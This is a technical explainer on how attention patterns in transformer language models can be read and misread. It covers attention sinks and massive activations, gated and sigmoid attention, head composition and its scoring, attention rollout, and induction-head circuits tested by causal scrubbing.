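Normalisation turns these extreme values into a sink. Before each attention layer, Llama divides the residual vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of coordinates. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which two are 3,000 and 1,500 and the rest are about 1 in size. Its length is about 3,355. After normalisation, the two large coordinates are 57.2 and 28.6, and the others are about 0.02. Another token with the same two extreme values would have almost the same normalised vector, whatever its other coordinates were.

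Sun and colleagues measured this effect in Llama 2 7B. Tokens that differed before the second MLP layer had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. W_K therefore receives nearly the same vector in every text and produces nearly the same key. These keys occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's key space, while other tokens' keys occupy a separate, larger region. The queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the constant key than to the other keys in heads with a sink, but not in heads without one.

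W_V also acts on this nearly constant vector, so training can make the sink's value vector small for all texts at once. This would explain how a token with a very large residual vector can contribute so little.

Part of the evidence that queries lie closer to the sink's key is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of one head with a sink and one without. Such plots can distort distances, but Gu and colleagues measured small angles between the first key and later queries in Llama 3 8B, which supports the same account.

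Gu and colleagues also ran a test that separates this mechanism from the one in GPT-2. They counted the heads in which the first token received an average weight above 0.3, using ordinary text, random tokens, and one token repeated throughout:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

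Llama's rotary encoding adds no position vector to the residual stream, so when all tokens are the same, every head averages identical messages and every position ends up with the same residual vector as the first. Gu and colleagues prove this and observe that all the tokens then have massive activations, which spreads the attention among them. GPT-2's position vectors still distinguish the first position, so its sink remains. Both results are expected if GPT-2's sink depends on the position vector and Llama's depends on the first token having a different residual vector from the rest.

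### When sinks appear in training

In 2024, Gu and colleagues studied how sinks form by training small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. In a 20,000-step run, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened it. Models trained on too little data overfitted and didn't develop a sink.

Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, had a less regular effect. Without it, 15 percent of heads had a sink. With a weight decay of 0.5, the share rose to 41 percent, although the validation loss was slightly worse (3.80 instead of 3.72). At 5.0, almost no sinks formed and the model predicted text badly.

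Sun and colleagues later found similar trends in models of 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Switching off weight decay reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0 to 33.8 percent, and doubling the training data raised it to 63.3 percent. They suggest this share roughly indicates how well optimisation is going. It can only do so within one architecture, because other designs have few sinks and predict text just as well.

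### Changing one part of the design

The 7-billion-parameter models were also a test of the proposed mechanism, since Sun and colleagues could change one part of the design and train again from scratch. They began with normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each attention and MLP layer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
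| After each layer, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives greatly reduced the massive activations, but the sinks remained. Llama models thus use massive activations to make sinks but can form sinks without them. The bounded function can't shrink the other coordinates when one is extreme, yet the first token was still the sink with this function, and Sun and colleagues don't identify how the model formed it. Replacing the MLP layers with a single linear map or with more attention layers didn't prevent sinks either.

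Head dimension, or width, had a much larger effect. If a sink needs a separate region of key space, narrow heads should have difficulty forming one. Reducing head width from 128 to 8 lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46.0 to 4.1 percent, but it also made the whole model smaller and worse, with perplexity rising from 10.1 to 11.3. A fairer comparison uses more heads when they are narrower, which keeps the total width constant. With 512 heads of width 8, 11.0 percent had a sink, compared with 52.1 percent for 16 heads of width 256. Perplexity still differed (10.7 and 10.1), but by less, so width itself seems to matter.

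Sun and colleagues tested the effect of context length by varying which positions counted towards the training loss. Sinks were about as common with a maximum context of 256 tokens (42.1 percent of heads) as with 4,096 (46.0 percent). When only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted, the share fell to 13.0 percent, perplexity did not change, and the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. Massive activations can therefore occur without many sinks, and the reverse is also possible.

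Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when predicting from short contexts. This is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' finding that sinks became more common as training texts got longer. The findings may not conflict directly, because the two studies used models of very different sizes and Barbero and colleagues also included shorter texts. But they don't support a simple rule that sinks increase or decrease with context length.

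Attention sinks may depend as much on which positions the loss covers as on the length of the text. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about a million parameters to retrieve a value from a sequence of symbols. The first token received 31.6 percent of the attention on average when the loss covered every position, and 4.9 percent when it covered only the answer. A head trained on every position will more often have nothing useful to write. The result is suggestive at most, because the models were tiny and barely learned the task.

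### Gating a head's output

If sinks exist to silence heads, a model with another way to silence them should need fewer sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, add a gate between the weighted average of the values, r_i, and the output matrix:

g_i = σ(W_g x_i),  h_i = W_O (g_i ⊙ r_i)

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate can have one value for every coordinate of r_i or a single value for the whole head. Gate values near zero make the head's output close to zero, wherever it attends.

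In their measurements, the first token received an average of 46.7 percent of the attention without gates and 4.8 percent with them. In layer 21, its share fell from 83 to 4 percent. The gates also improved prediction. In models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, a gate for every coordinate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. One gate per head, which adds only 1.6 million parameters, lowered it to 5.792. Gating the queries or keys instead helped little.

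Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in their own models and varied what the gate could depend on:

| Gate | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% |
| From the current residual vector, one value per coordinate | 4.5% |
| From the current residual vector, one value per head | 6.4% |
| From the current residual vector, one value shared by all heads | 31.2% |
| Learned constant for each head | 41.3% |
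| From the position only, or from the token's embedding only | 41.1%, 31.1% |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all of these models. Only gates that could silence individual heads depending on the context removed most of the sinks. This is good causal evidence that much of what sinks do in ordinary models is switch heads off.

Adding gates isn't enough to remove attention sinks if training leaves the gates open. Rizwan and colleagues found no clear effect of gating in their tiny models, where results varied widely between training runs. Their gates had an average value of 0.686, whereas they cite an average of 0.116 for Qiu and colleagues' gates, which were trained for far longer.

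A gate's effect on a head's output doesn't appear in the attention pattern, which makes the pattern harder to read. In the "red green blue" example, a sink with a weight of 0.862 reduced the head's output to 13.8 percent, and the pattern showed this. A gate of 0.138 has the same effect on the output, but the weights on the three words remain 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so a nearly silent head looks fully active. To correct for this, one has to record g_i along with the pattern and multiply each row by it, which is simple if the head has a single gate value.

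A gate with a value for every coordinate changes more than the head's strength. The contribution from position j to position i becomes

A_ij W_O diag(g_i) W_V x_j

where diag(g_i) is the matrix that multiplies each coordinate by its gate value. Since g_i now sits between W_O and W_V, the head no longer has one fixed W_OV, and what it moves from a token depends on which position attends. Such a head could avoid the "keep in mind" error. After "in" it could open the coordinates that raise "mind", and after "at" those that raise "bay". Qiu and colleagues give this extra flexibility as one reason why gating improves prediction. For an analyst, it means that freezing the attention pattern no longer makes the head linear unless the gates are frozen too.

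These complications already affect large models. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, still have softmax attention, and those layers use gates. They note that the model's technical report gives benchmark results but no measurements of sinks.

### Changing the softmax

Another remedy is to drop the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. They found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

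For scores of 3, 1 and 0, the sigmoid weights are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50. They don't add up to 1, and adding a fourth token to the text would leave all three unchanged. Each weight therefore measures how well a token matches in absolute terms, so one can compare sigmoid weights between texts more directly than softmax weights.

A smaller change keeps the softmax and adds one learned number c per head to its denominator:

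A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(c) + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

This has the same effect as a sink with a score of c and a message of zero, but it doesn't use up a real token. With c = 5, the three words receive the same small weights as next to the sink in the earlier example, but the remaining 0.862 isn't assigned to any position. A plot of the pattern has no column for it, so the row looks dim.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned sink of this kind. The Chinese AI company MiniMax tested the design in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). The model uses sparse attention, in which each head reads only selected blocks of the text. In some heads, the learned sink took over most of the attention that the first token would otherwise have received, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink.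 Perplexity didn't improve consistently, so MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design.

Judging from the formula, the first token might keep this role because its score depends on the query as well as on its key, whereas c is the same at every position. With a first-token sink, the score that other tokens need to attract much attention can therefore vary with the query, which a constant doesn't allow. Lai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their result comes from a single pilot model with sparse attention, so it may not hold for gpt-oss itself. In a model with learned sinks, one still has to check both the first column of each head's pattern and the share of attention that goes to no token.

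## How earlier heads shape a later head's attention

The column labels of an attention pattern show the original tokens, but from the second layer on, a head that attends to "dog" reads a mixture of that token and any information earlier heads have moved to that position.

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. A position's own token contributed a median of 30.6 percent after the first layer and progressively less in deeper layers, though it usually remained the largest single contributor. A trained linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search could usually identify which token of the sentence a vector had started from, but it sometimes failed in later layers. Token labels are therefore informative but incomplete. Brunner and colleagues object in particular to adding up the attention a position receives over several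 layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of tokens in each layer.

### Three ways for heads to combine

An earlier head can affect what a later head reads from the residual stream through W_Q, W_K or W_V. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition.

Take head 1 in the first layer and head 2 in the second, with attention patterns A1 and A2. Leave out the other heads, the MLP layers and normalisation. If x_j is the starting vector at position j, head 2 finds x_j + a_j there, where

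a_j = the sum, over positions k, of A1_jk W_OV1 x_k

The score that head 2 gives to positions i and j, before division by √d, is then

(x_i + a_i)ᵀ W_QK2 (x_j + a_j)

Multiplying this out gives four terms:

- x_iᵀ W_QK2 x_j compares the two tokens themselves, as in a one-layer model.
- a_iᵀ W_QK2 x_j is Q-composition. Head 1 has changed the query by bringing information to the attending position.
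- x_iᵀ W_QK2 a_j is K-composition. Head 1 has changed the key by bringing information to the source position.
- a_iᵀ W_QK2 a_j uses what head 1 wrote on both sides. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that Q- and K-composition together bound this term, so it adds no independent channel.

Here is an invented example of K-composition. The text is a start token followed by "old dog young dog it". From each "dog", head 1 gives the adjective before it a weight of 0.9 and the start token 0.1. From everywhere else it attends only to the start token, whose message is zero. Head 2, at "it", gives every "dog" a score of 2 and everything else 0. Full attention from head 1 to "old" would add 4 to a position's score in head 2, while its attention to other tokens adds nothing. The first "dog" therefore gains 0.9 × 4 = 3.6:

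| Head 2, attending from "it" | start | old | dog | young | dog | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without K-composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight without K-composition | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.394 | 0.053 | 0.394 | 0.053 |
| Score with K-composition | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight with K-composition | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

Head 2 attends much more to one "dog" than to another, identical "dog", and its attention pattern alone doesn't explain why. The difference comes from the word "old", even though head 2 gives that word a weight of only 0.004.

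In Q-composition, an earlier head changes a later head's query. If an earlier head had brought "old" to the position of "it", the query there would change, and so would the scores of all the source positions. In GPT-2, some heads direct later heads' attention away from a repeated name by changing their queries.

V-composition leaves head 2's attention alone and changes what it moves. The part of its output that comes from head 1 is

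the sum over j of A2_ij W_OV2 a_j = the sum over k of (A2A1)_ik W_OV2 W_OV1 x_k

The right-hand side is the formula for a single head with attention pattern A2A1 and matrix W_OV2 W_OV1. Elhage and colleagues call this head a virtual attention head. In the example, its attention weight from "it" to "old" is 0.960 × 0.9 = 0.86. Head 2 can therefore deliver information about "old" to "it" while hardly attending to "old", as long as W_OV2 reads what head 1 wrote.

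Only V-composition reduces to another head in this way. When both attention patterns are fixed, each head moves information linearly, so the two steps multiply into a single linear map. Q- and K-composition act on the later head's scores, which then pass through the softmax, so they change its attention pattern.

Virtual heads could perform many functions. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that two previous-token heads in a row may already do this. A head that finds the subject of a clause could also combine with one that finds the previous clause, to find that clause's subject. Many virtual heads are possible in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads in 12 layers form 9,504 pairs in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. But a virtual head has an effect only if its matrix product is large enough, and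 for many pairs the product may be close to zero.

### When a pattern can be read directly

Elhage and colleagues draw from this a typology of how attention patterns can mislead, which they limit to models without MLP layers. If a head acts alone, it compares the original tokens, moves information about them and writes directly to the logits. A large weight then does mean that one token attended to another because of what the two tokens are, and the head's OV table gives the effect on the prediction. The simple reading can fail in three ways when heads combine:

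| Type | Simple reading of a large weight | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The present token calls for the attended token | An earlier head brought in the information that shaped the query |
| K-composition | The attended token itself is a good match | Information that an earlier head copied to its position is the match |
| V-composition | The head moves information about the attended token | The head moves information about another token, which an earlier head had copied there |

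K-composition also makes the earlier head's pattern hard to interpret. In the example, head 1 attends from nouns to adjectives, but only head 2's scores show why. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about induction heads, which depend on an earlier head whose pattern shows only attention to the previous token.

In an ordinary transformer, MLP layers can also change queries, keys and values. A head with no significant composition with earlier heads may still be responding to something an MLP layer computed, so meeting the typology's condition isn't enough to justify a direct reading in these models.

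### Scoring composition from the weights

To find out which heads combine, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices of the two heads and measure the size of the product. The measure is the Frobenius norm, written ‖M‖, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms of the separate matrices gives a composition score between 0 and 1:

- Q-composition: ‖W_QK2ᵀ W_OV1‖ / (‖W_QK2‖ ‖W_OV1‖)
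- K-composition: ‖W_QK2 W_OV1‖ / (‖W_QK2‖ ‖W_OV1‖)
- V-composition: ‖W_OV2 W_OV1‖ / (‖W_OV2‖ ‖W_OV1‖)

The composition score between two heads is high when the directions the earlier head writes to most strongly are those the later head reads most strongly. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape and diagrammed the results for a small two-layer model without MLP layers. The diagram showed only K-composition, between one first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token and several second-layer heads.

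They later found that a bug had affected this diagram. To save time, their software reordered matrix products, which is valid for computing eigenvalues but not Frobenius norms. For example, suppose A and B are 2 × 2 matrices of zeros, except for a 1 in the top right corner of A and a 1 in the top left corner of B. Then AB is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while BA equals A, with norm 1. The faulty score measured how far a later head built its query from the same subspace into which the earlier head moved information. Induction heads do this, so the score picked them out and filtered out other kinds of composition.

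The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, so the main finding holds. It also shows that two of the induction heads read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. This contradicts the original claim that K-composition with the previous-token head was the only significant composition in the model.

Even a correctly computed score can rank pairs of heads misleadingly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that directions with large singular values dominate the score, so two heads can score highly because they share a few strong directions. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and measures only how far the heads' weight subspaces overlap, by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them.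 Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3 percent by either measure, which an analyst would want to look at first, the correlations were only −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19 for queries, keys and values.

In a two-layer model, the overlap measure showed the connections between previous-token and induction heads more clearly than the composition score did. However, the overlap measure ignores strength, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its main one.

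Wang kept the original score and calculated its chance level. If one head's subspace has a random orientation, the squared score averages exactly 1/D, where D is the width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, with D = 768, that corresponds to a score of about 0.036. These are the shares of head pairs whose squared score lies at least two standard deviations above or below chance:

| Model | Q: above / below | K: above / below | V: above / below |
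|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61% / 27% | 55% / 34% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 70% / 15% | 63% / 23% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 52% / 12% | 55% / 14% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50% / 10% | 84% / 4% | 31% / 50% |

Before training, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs lie that far out on either side. Training therefore aligns many heads with the queries and keys of later heads and turns most pairs away from V-composition. Wang leaves the reason open. In the two Pythia models whose training Wang followed, the high scores appeared within the first thousand steps, and the low scores appeared only after that.

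In GPT-2 small, 47 percent of head pairs score above chance when averaged over the three kinds of composition, so a significant score reveals little about any one pair. The weights also show only which channels exist, not whether the model uses them on a given text. Wang therefore tested the map by ablation. Grouping the heads of GPT-2 small by their strongest connections put all five known induction heads into one group of 30. Freezing this group's outputs at their averages removed 94.7 percent of the model's advantage on repeated random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent. Wang had therefore used the scores to find other heads that matter for copying, although the test doesn't show which individual connections they use.

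### Removing paths by length

A low V-composition score for each pair doesn't rule out that thousands of virtual heads matter together. One can't simply set them to zero, because they exist only in the expanded formula and have no activations of their own. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove them all by running the model repeatedly:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
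2. Run it with those patterns frozen. Save each head's output but add zero to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path from embedding to unembedding now affects the prediction.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The heads computed these from the token embeddings alone, so the prediction now includes paths through one head but none through two. Save the new outputs as well.
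4. Add the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in paths through two heads, and continue in this way for deeper models.

Each run allows paths one head longer than the run before, and the resulting drop in the model's prediction error is the marginal effect of those longer paths. In the two-layer model, virtual heads had a fairly small effect. Most of the benefit came from individual heads, mainly those in the second layer.

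Every run uses the original attention patterns, so the effects of Q- and K-composition on where heads attend remain in place throughout. The experiment therefore shows only that virtual heads mattered little in this model, and composition may still have mattered in other ways. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. Wang's scores give some reason to doubt this, since V-composition is mostly below chance in models up to Pythia-6.9B. But around 30 percent of the head pairs in Pythia-6.9B score above chance, and the scores don't measure how much those pairs affect its predictions.

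### Multiplying patterns across layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back through all the layers to the input tokens. Their method, attention rollout, averages the patterns of all the heads in a layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together. With two layers of one head each, it gives

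(½ I + ½ A2)(½ I + ½ A1) = ¼ (I + A1 + A2 + A2A1)

The formula for virtual heads makes it possible to check what this leaves out. With frozen patterns and no MLP layers, the two layers actually compute

I + A1 ⊗ W_OV1 + A2 ⊗ W_OV2 + A2A1 ⊗ W_OV2 W_OV1

Rollout tracks the correct paths, including the virtual head's path through both layers. But it omits every W_OV, so it would be exact (up to the factor of ¼) only if heads copied vectors unchanged.

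Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A variant that treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow reached 0.70. For a version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for maximum flow. Rollout clearly helped in the small model, where raw attention in the upper layers was almost uniform, but the gain was much smaller in BERT.

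Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that a causal mask biases rollout toward the initial tokens, so rollout needs correcting before it is used. Attention sinks make this bias worse. Suppose every layer's averaged pattern gives the first token a weight of 0.6 from each later position. Mixing with the identity matrix halves that weight to 0.3, and any weight that reaches the first token stays there, because that token can attend only to itself. After ten layers, all the other tokens together have 0.7¹⁰ of the weight, or less than 3 percent. Rollout would then attribute nearly everything to a token whose messages may be close to zero.

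The rows of a rollout matrix can also become alike without a sink. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this by the largest difference between any two rows. When that difference is small, every position has almost the same list of sources, so rollout can no longer show what a particular position drew on. In their models, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. They use rollout only to diagnose how attention spreads, not to explain predictions.

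Another problem with rollout is that it mixes attention and the residual stream in fixed, equal parts. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) measure each token's contribution instead. For each layer, they apply the value matrix, the output matrix and normalisation, then compare each token's resulting vector with the layer's whole output. The closer the two are, the larger the token's contribution. They then multiply the layers' contribution matrices, as in rollout. In deletion tests on BERT and two related models, the scores were more faithful than those from rollout and several gradient methods.

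Multiplying sizes still isn't the same as multiplying matrices. If head 1 writes a large vector and head 2 reads other directions at the same position, W_OV2 W_OV1 x can be zero although both heads make large contributions. The text about the two dogs shows what follows from this. These are the rollout values for "it":

| start | old | dog | young | dog | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.240 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.251 |

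The start token has the largest share even though its message in head 1 is zero. Suppose W_OV2 moves only the kind of animal, not what head 1 wrote. Then no information about "old" reaches "it" through the virtual head, but rollout still gives "old" 0.217. "Old" does have a large effect on attention, since the weight on the first "dog" would be 0.394 instead of 0.960 without K-composition. Rollout cannot measure that effect because it treats the 0.960 as fixed.

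## Induction heads: a pattern explained by its circuit

Induction heads are the best-understood case of K-composition. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's probability. In small models without MLP layers, researchers can trace its attention pattern to the weights of two heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models and argued that these heads may account for most of the benefit that language models get from earlier context.

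### The circuit on one string

In the text "Dursley met Dursley", a model's tokenizer might split each name into "D", "urs" and "ley". After reading the second "urs", the model has to predict "ley".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the previous token's identity into the current position's residual stream, using different directions from those that hold the current token. After this layer, the vector at the first "ley" encodes both that the current token is "ley" and that the previous token was "urs".

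In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the current token, "urs". Its W_K reads the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so each key represents the preceding token. Only one key matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a match gives a score of 8, the start token has a score of 4, and everything else has a score of 0:

| | start | D | urs | ley | met | D | urs |
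|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding token, as held in the key | – | start | D | urs | ley | met | D |
| Score from the last "urs" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The head's OV circuit then copies the attended token. If full attention to a token adds 5 to that token's own logit, the head adds 4.9 to the logit of "ley".

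In the notation for composition, the term that produces the match is x_iᵀ W_QK2 W_OV1 x_(j−1), where the subscript 1 marks the previous-token head and 2 marks the induction head. This term compares the current token, x_i, with x_(j−1), the token before the attended one, and doesn't include the attended token, x_j. Olsson and colleagues write that information about the attended token is "quite irrelevant" to where the induction head attends, although extremely important for the output.

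Two changes to the text show that the attention weight depends on the token before the attended position, not the token at that position. If "mouse" replaces the first "ley", the key there still records "urs", so the weight is still 0.98, but the head now raises the logit of "mouse". If the first name is instead "Dudley", with the tokens "D", "ud" and "ley", the key at "ley" records "ud" and no key matches. The weight on "ley" falls to 0.017 and the start token gets 0.90, although "ley" is the same token in the same place.

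A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because its attention score depends only on the tokens at the two positions and the distance between them, not on the token before the one it attends to.

In the same example, the second "D" attends to the first "urs", which is also three positions back. On a long repeated passage, every token attends the same distance back, so the large weights form a stripe parallel to the diagonal. Tom Lieberum saw this pattern in GPT-2 XL, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, and in head 20 of layer 21, almost every token in the repetition attended to the token after its counterpart in the original.

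### Reading the two attention patterns

Someone who knows the circuit can infer from the weight of 0.98 that "urs" came directly before the attended token and that the head is now raising the probability of "ley". If most of the weight is on the start token instead, the current token probably hasn't occurred before. Without knowing the circuit, someone might take the 0.98 weight as a sign that the head has learned how names are spelled.

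The previous-token head has an even simpler pattern, a stripe just below the diagonal on almost any text. In this circuit, what it writes at the first "ley" isn't used until the second "urs", when it acts through the induction head's keys. In a real text, that may be hundreds of tokens later. The previous-token head's attention pattern doesn't show this later use, so someone looking only at the pattern might naturally guess that the head helps to predict the next word from the last two.

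A second replication, by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, puts numbers on this contrast. He replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percentage points. A one-line rule therefore describes the previous-token head's pattern almost perfectly, but the pattern doesn't show what the head is for. The induction head's function is much easier to infer from its pattern, although the simple rule misses about a third of the head's effect.

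An induction head's stripe doesn't identify the circuit that produced it either. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies its position vector, so the induction head's query contains "position 2" (counting the start token as 0). The induction head converts this to the next position and attends there. This is Q-composition, and the earlier head's pattern shows attention to identical tokens instead of a stripe below the diagonal.

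Both circuits put the same large weight on "ley", but patching could distinguish them. If the query is taken from a text where the first "urs" is at a different position, attention should move to the position after that one under pointer arithmetic. Under K-composition it should stay on "ley", because the query represents only the current token. Pointer arithmetic needs position vectors in the residual stream, so the models that Olsson and colleagues trained themselves could not use it.

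### Prefix matching and copying

Reading weights is difficult in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Ordinary text would be a poor test because a head could attend to "ley" merely because "ley" often follows "urs". When the tokens are random, the only way to predict the next one is to use the repetition.

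They give each head two scores, averaged over ten examples:

- **Prefix matching** depends on the QK circuit. The input is a start token and 25 random tokens repeated four times. The score is the average attention weight from each token to the tokens that directly followed the same token in earlier repeats.
- **Copying** depends on the OV circuit. The input is 25 random tokens without repetition. The researchers multiply the head's output by the unembedding, subtract the average logit and set negative values to zero. They then calculate how much of the remaining increase goes to the token the head attends to, compared with all the tokens in the sample. The score runs from −1, if only other tokens gain, to 1, if only the attended token does.

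In small attention-only models, both scores correlate well with measures taken directly from the weights, including the eigenvalue test for copying. However, Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left out the start token when measuring the copying score, and they note that this gave unusually low scores to some heads that match prefixes on real text.

Three heads from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters show that a high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on the other:

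| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The head that copies best has the lowest prefix-matching score, so ranking these heads as copiers by their attention patterns would put it last.

The translation head matches prefixes well but copies weakly. When a sentence appears in English, then French, then German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. The stripe in its attention pattern isn't straight because word order and the number of tokens differ between languages. The head doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. A copying score based on the direct effect would miss any contribution made through those layers.

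The pattern-matching head was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65 percent of its attention to numbers from earlier lines of the same kind. For "January bird", it attended mostly to "April fish", which shares no word with it, and not to "grey bird". The head matched categories here, so the circuit must compare something more abstract than token identity.

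Olsson and colleagues chose these three heads by hand as examples. The examples show that a head with high prefix matching on random tokens can do something else on real text, but they don't show how common this is.

### How much of the pattern the simple circuit explains

The "Dursley" account makes specific claims about where the induction head's queries, keys and values come from. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test such claims. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain activations don't matter for the behaviour. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before when we replace those activations with ones from another text.

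Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads*, applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns, and measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The loss was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. Every result is the percentage of this 0.053 difference that a hypothesis restores.

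The simple account says that queries and values come only from the token embeddings, and keys only from what the previous-token head copies from the position before. It restored 35 percent. Chan and colleagues then allowed more information through, step by step:

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Also the usual contribution of every first-layer head from the current and previous tokens | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
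| 2. As 1, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. As 2, with the previous-token head and three others left intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. As 2, but in the queries those three others attend only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| 5. As 4, with a rule for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

In every row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36 in the first). This is consistent with each missing part weakening the head by its own factor, and it shows how three partly correct claims can combine into a poor explanation.

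The queries had the largest gap. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream, and the induction head seems to rely on the sum of this copy and the token's embedding. It still compares the current token with an earlier one. Including the last three tokens also helped, possibly because the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do in "Dursley". Chan and colleagues also considered that the keys might favour certain attended tokens, which would make x_j slightly relevant to the match after all.

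The attention patterns of the three other heads in hypotheses 3 and 4 matter little, although they look important. One of these heads attends from "Democratic" to every earlier "Democratic" in the text, so its pattern changes completely from one text to the next. But the heads are in the first layer, where identical tokens have identical value vectors in this model, so attending to five copies of a token produces the same output as attending to the current one. Replacing the patterns in the queries with attention to the current token therefore lowered the result by only about one percentage point (97 instead of 98).

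The previous-token head's pattern also has exceptions. In "I've" it attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe, and at full stops it attends more to the current token than usual. A crude rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical raised the result for the keys from 91 to 94 percent. This is consistent with Scherlis's 99 percent, because he gave his head perfect previous-token attention, whereas Chan and colleagues gave theirs the attention weights from another text, so the exceptions fell in the wrong places.

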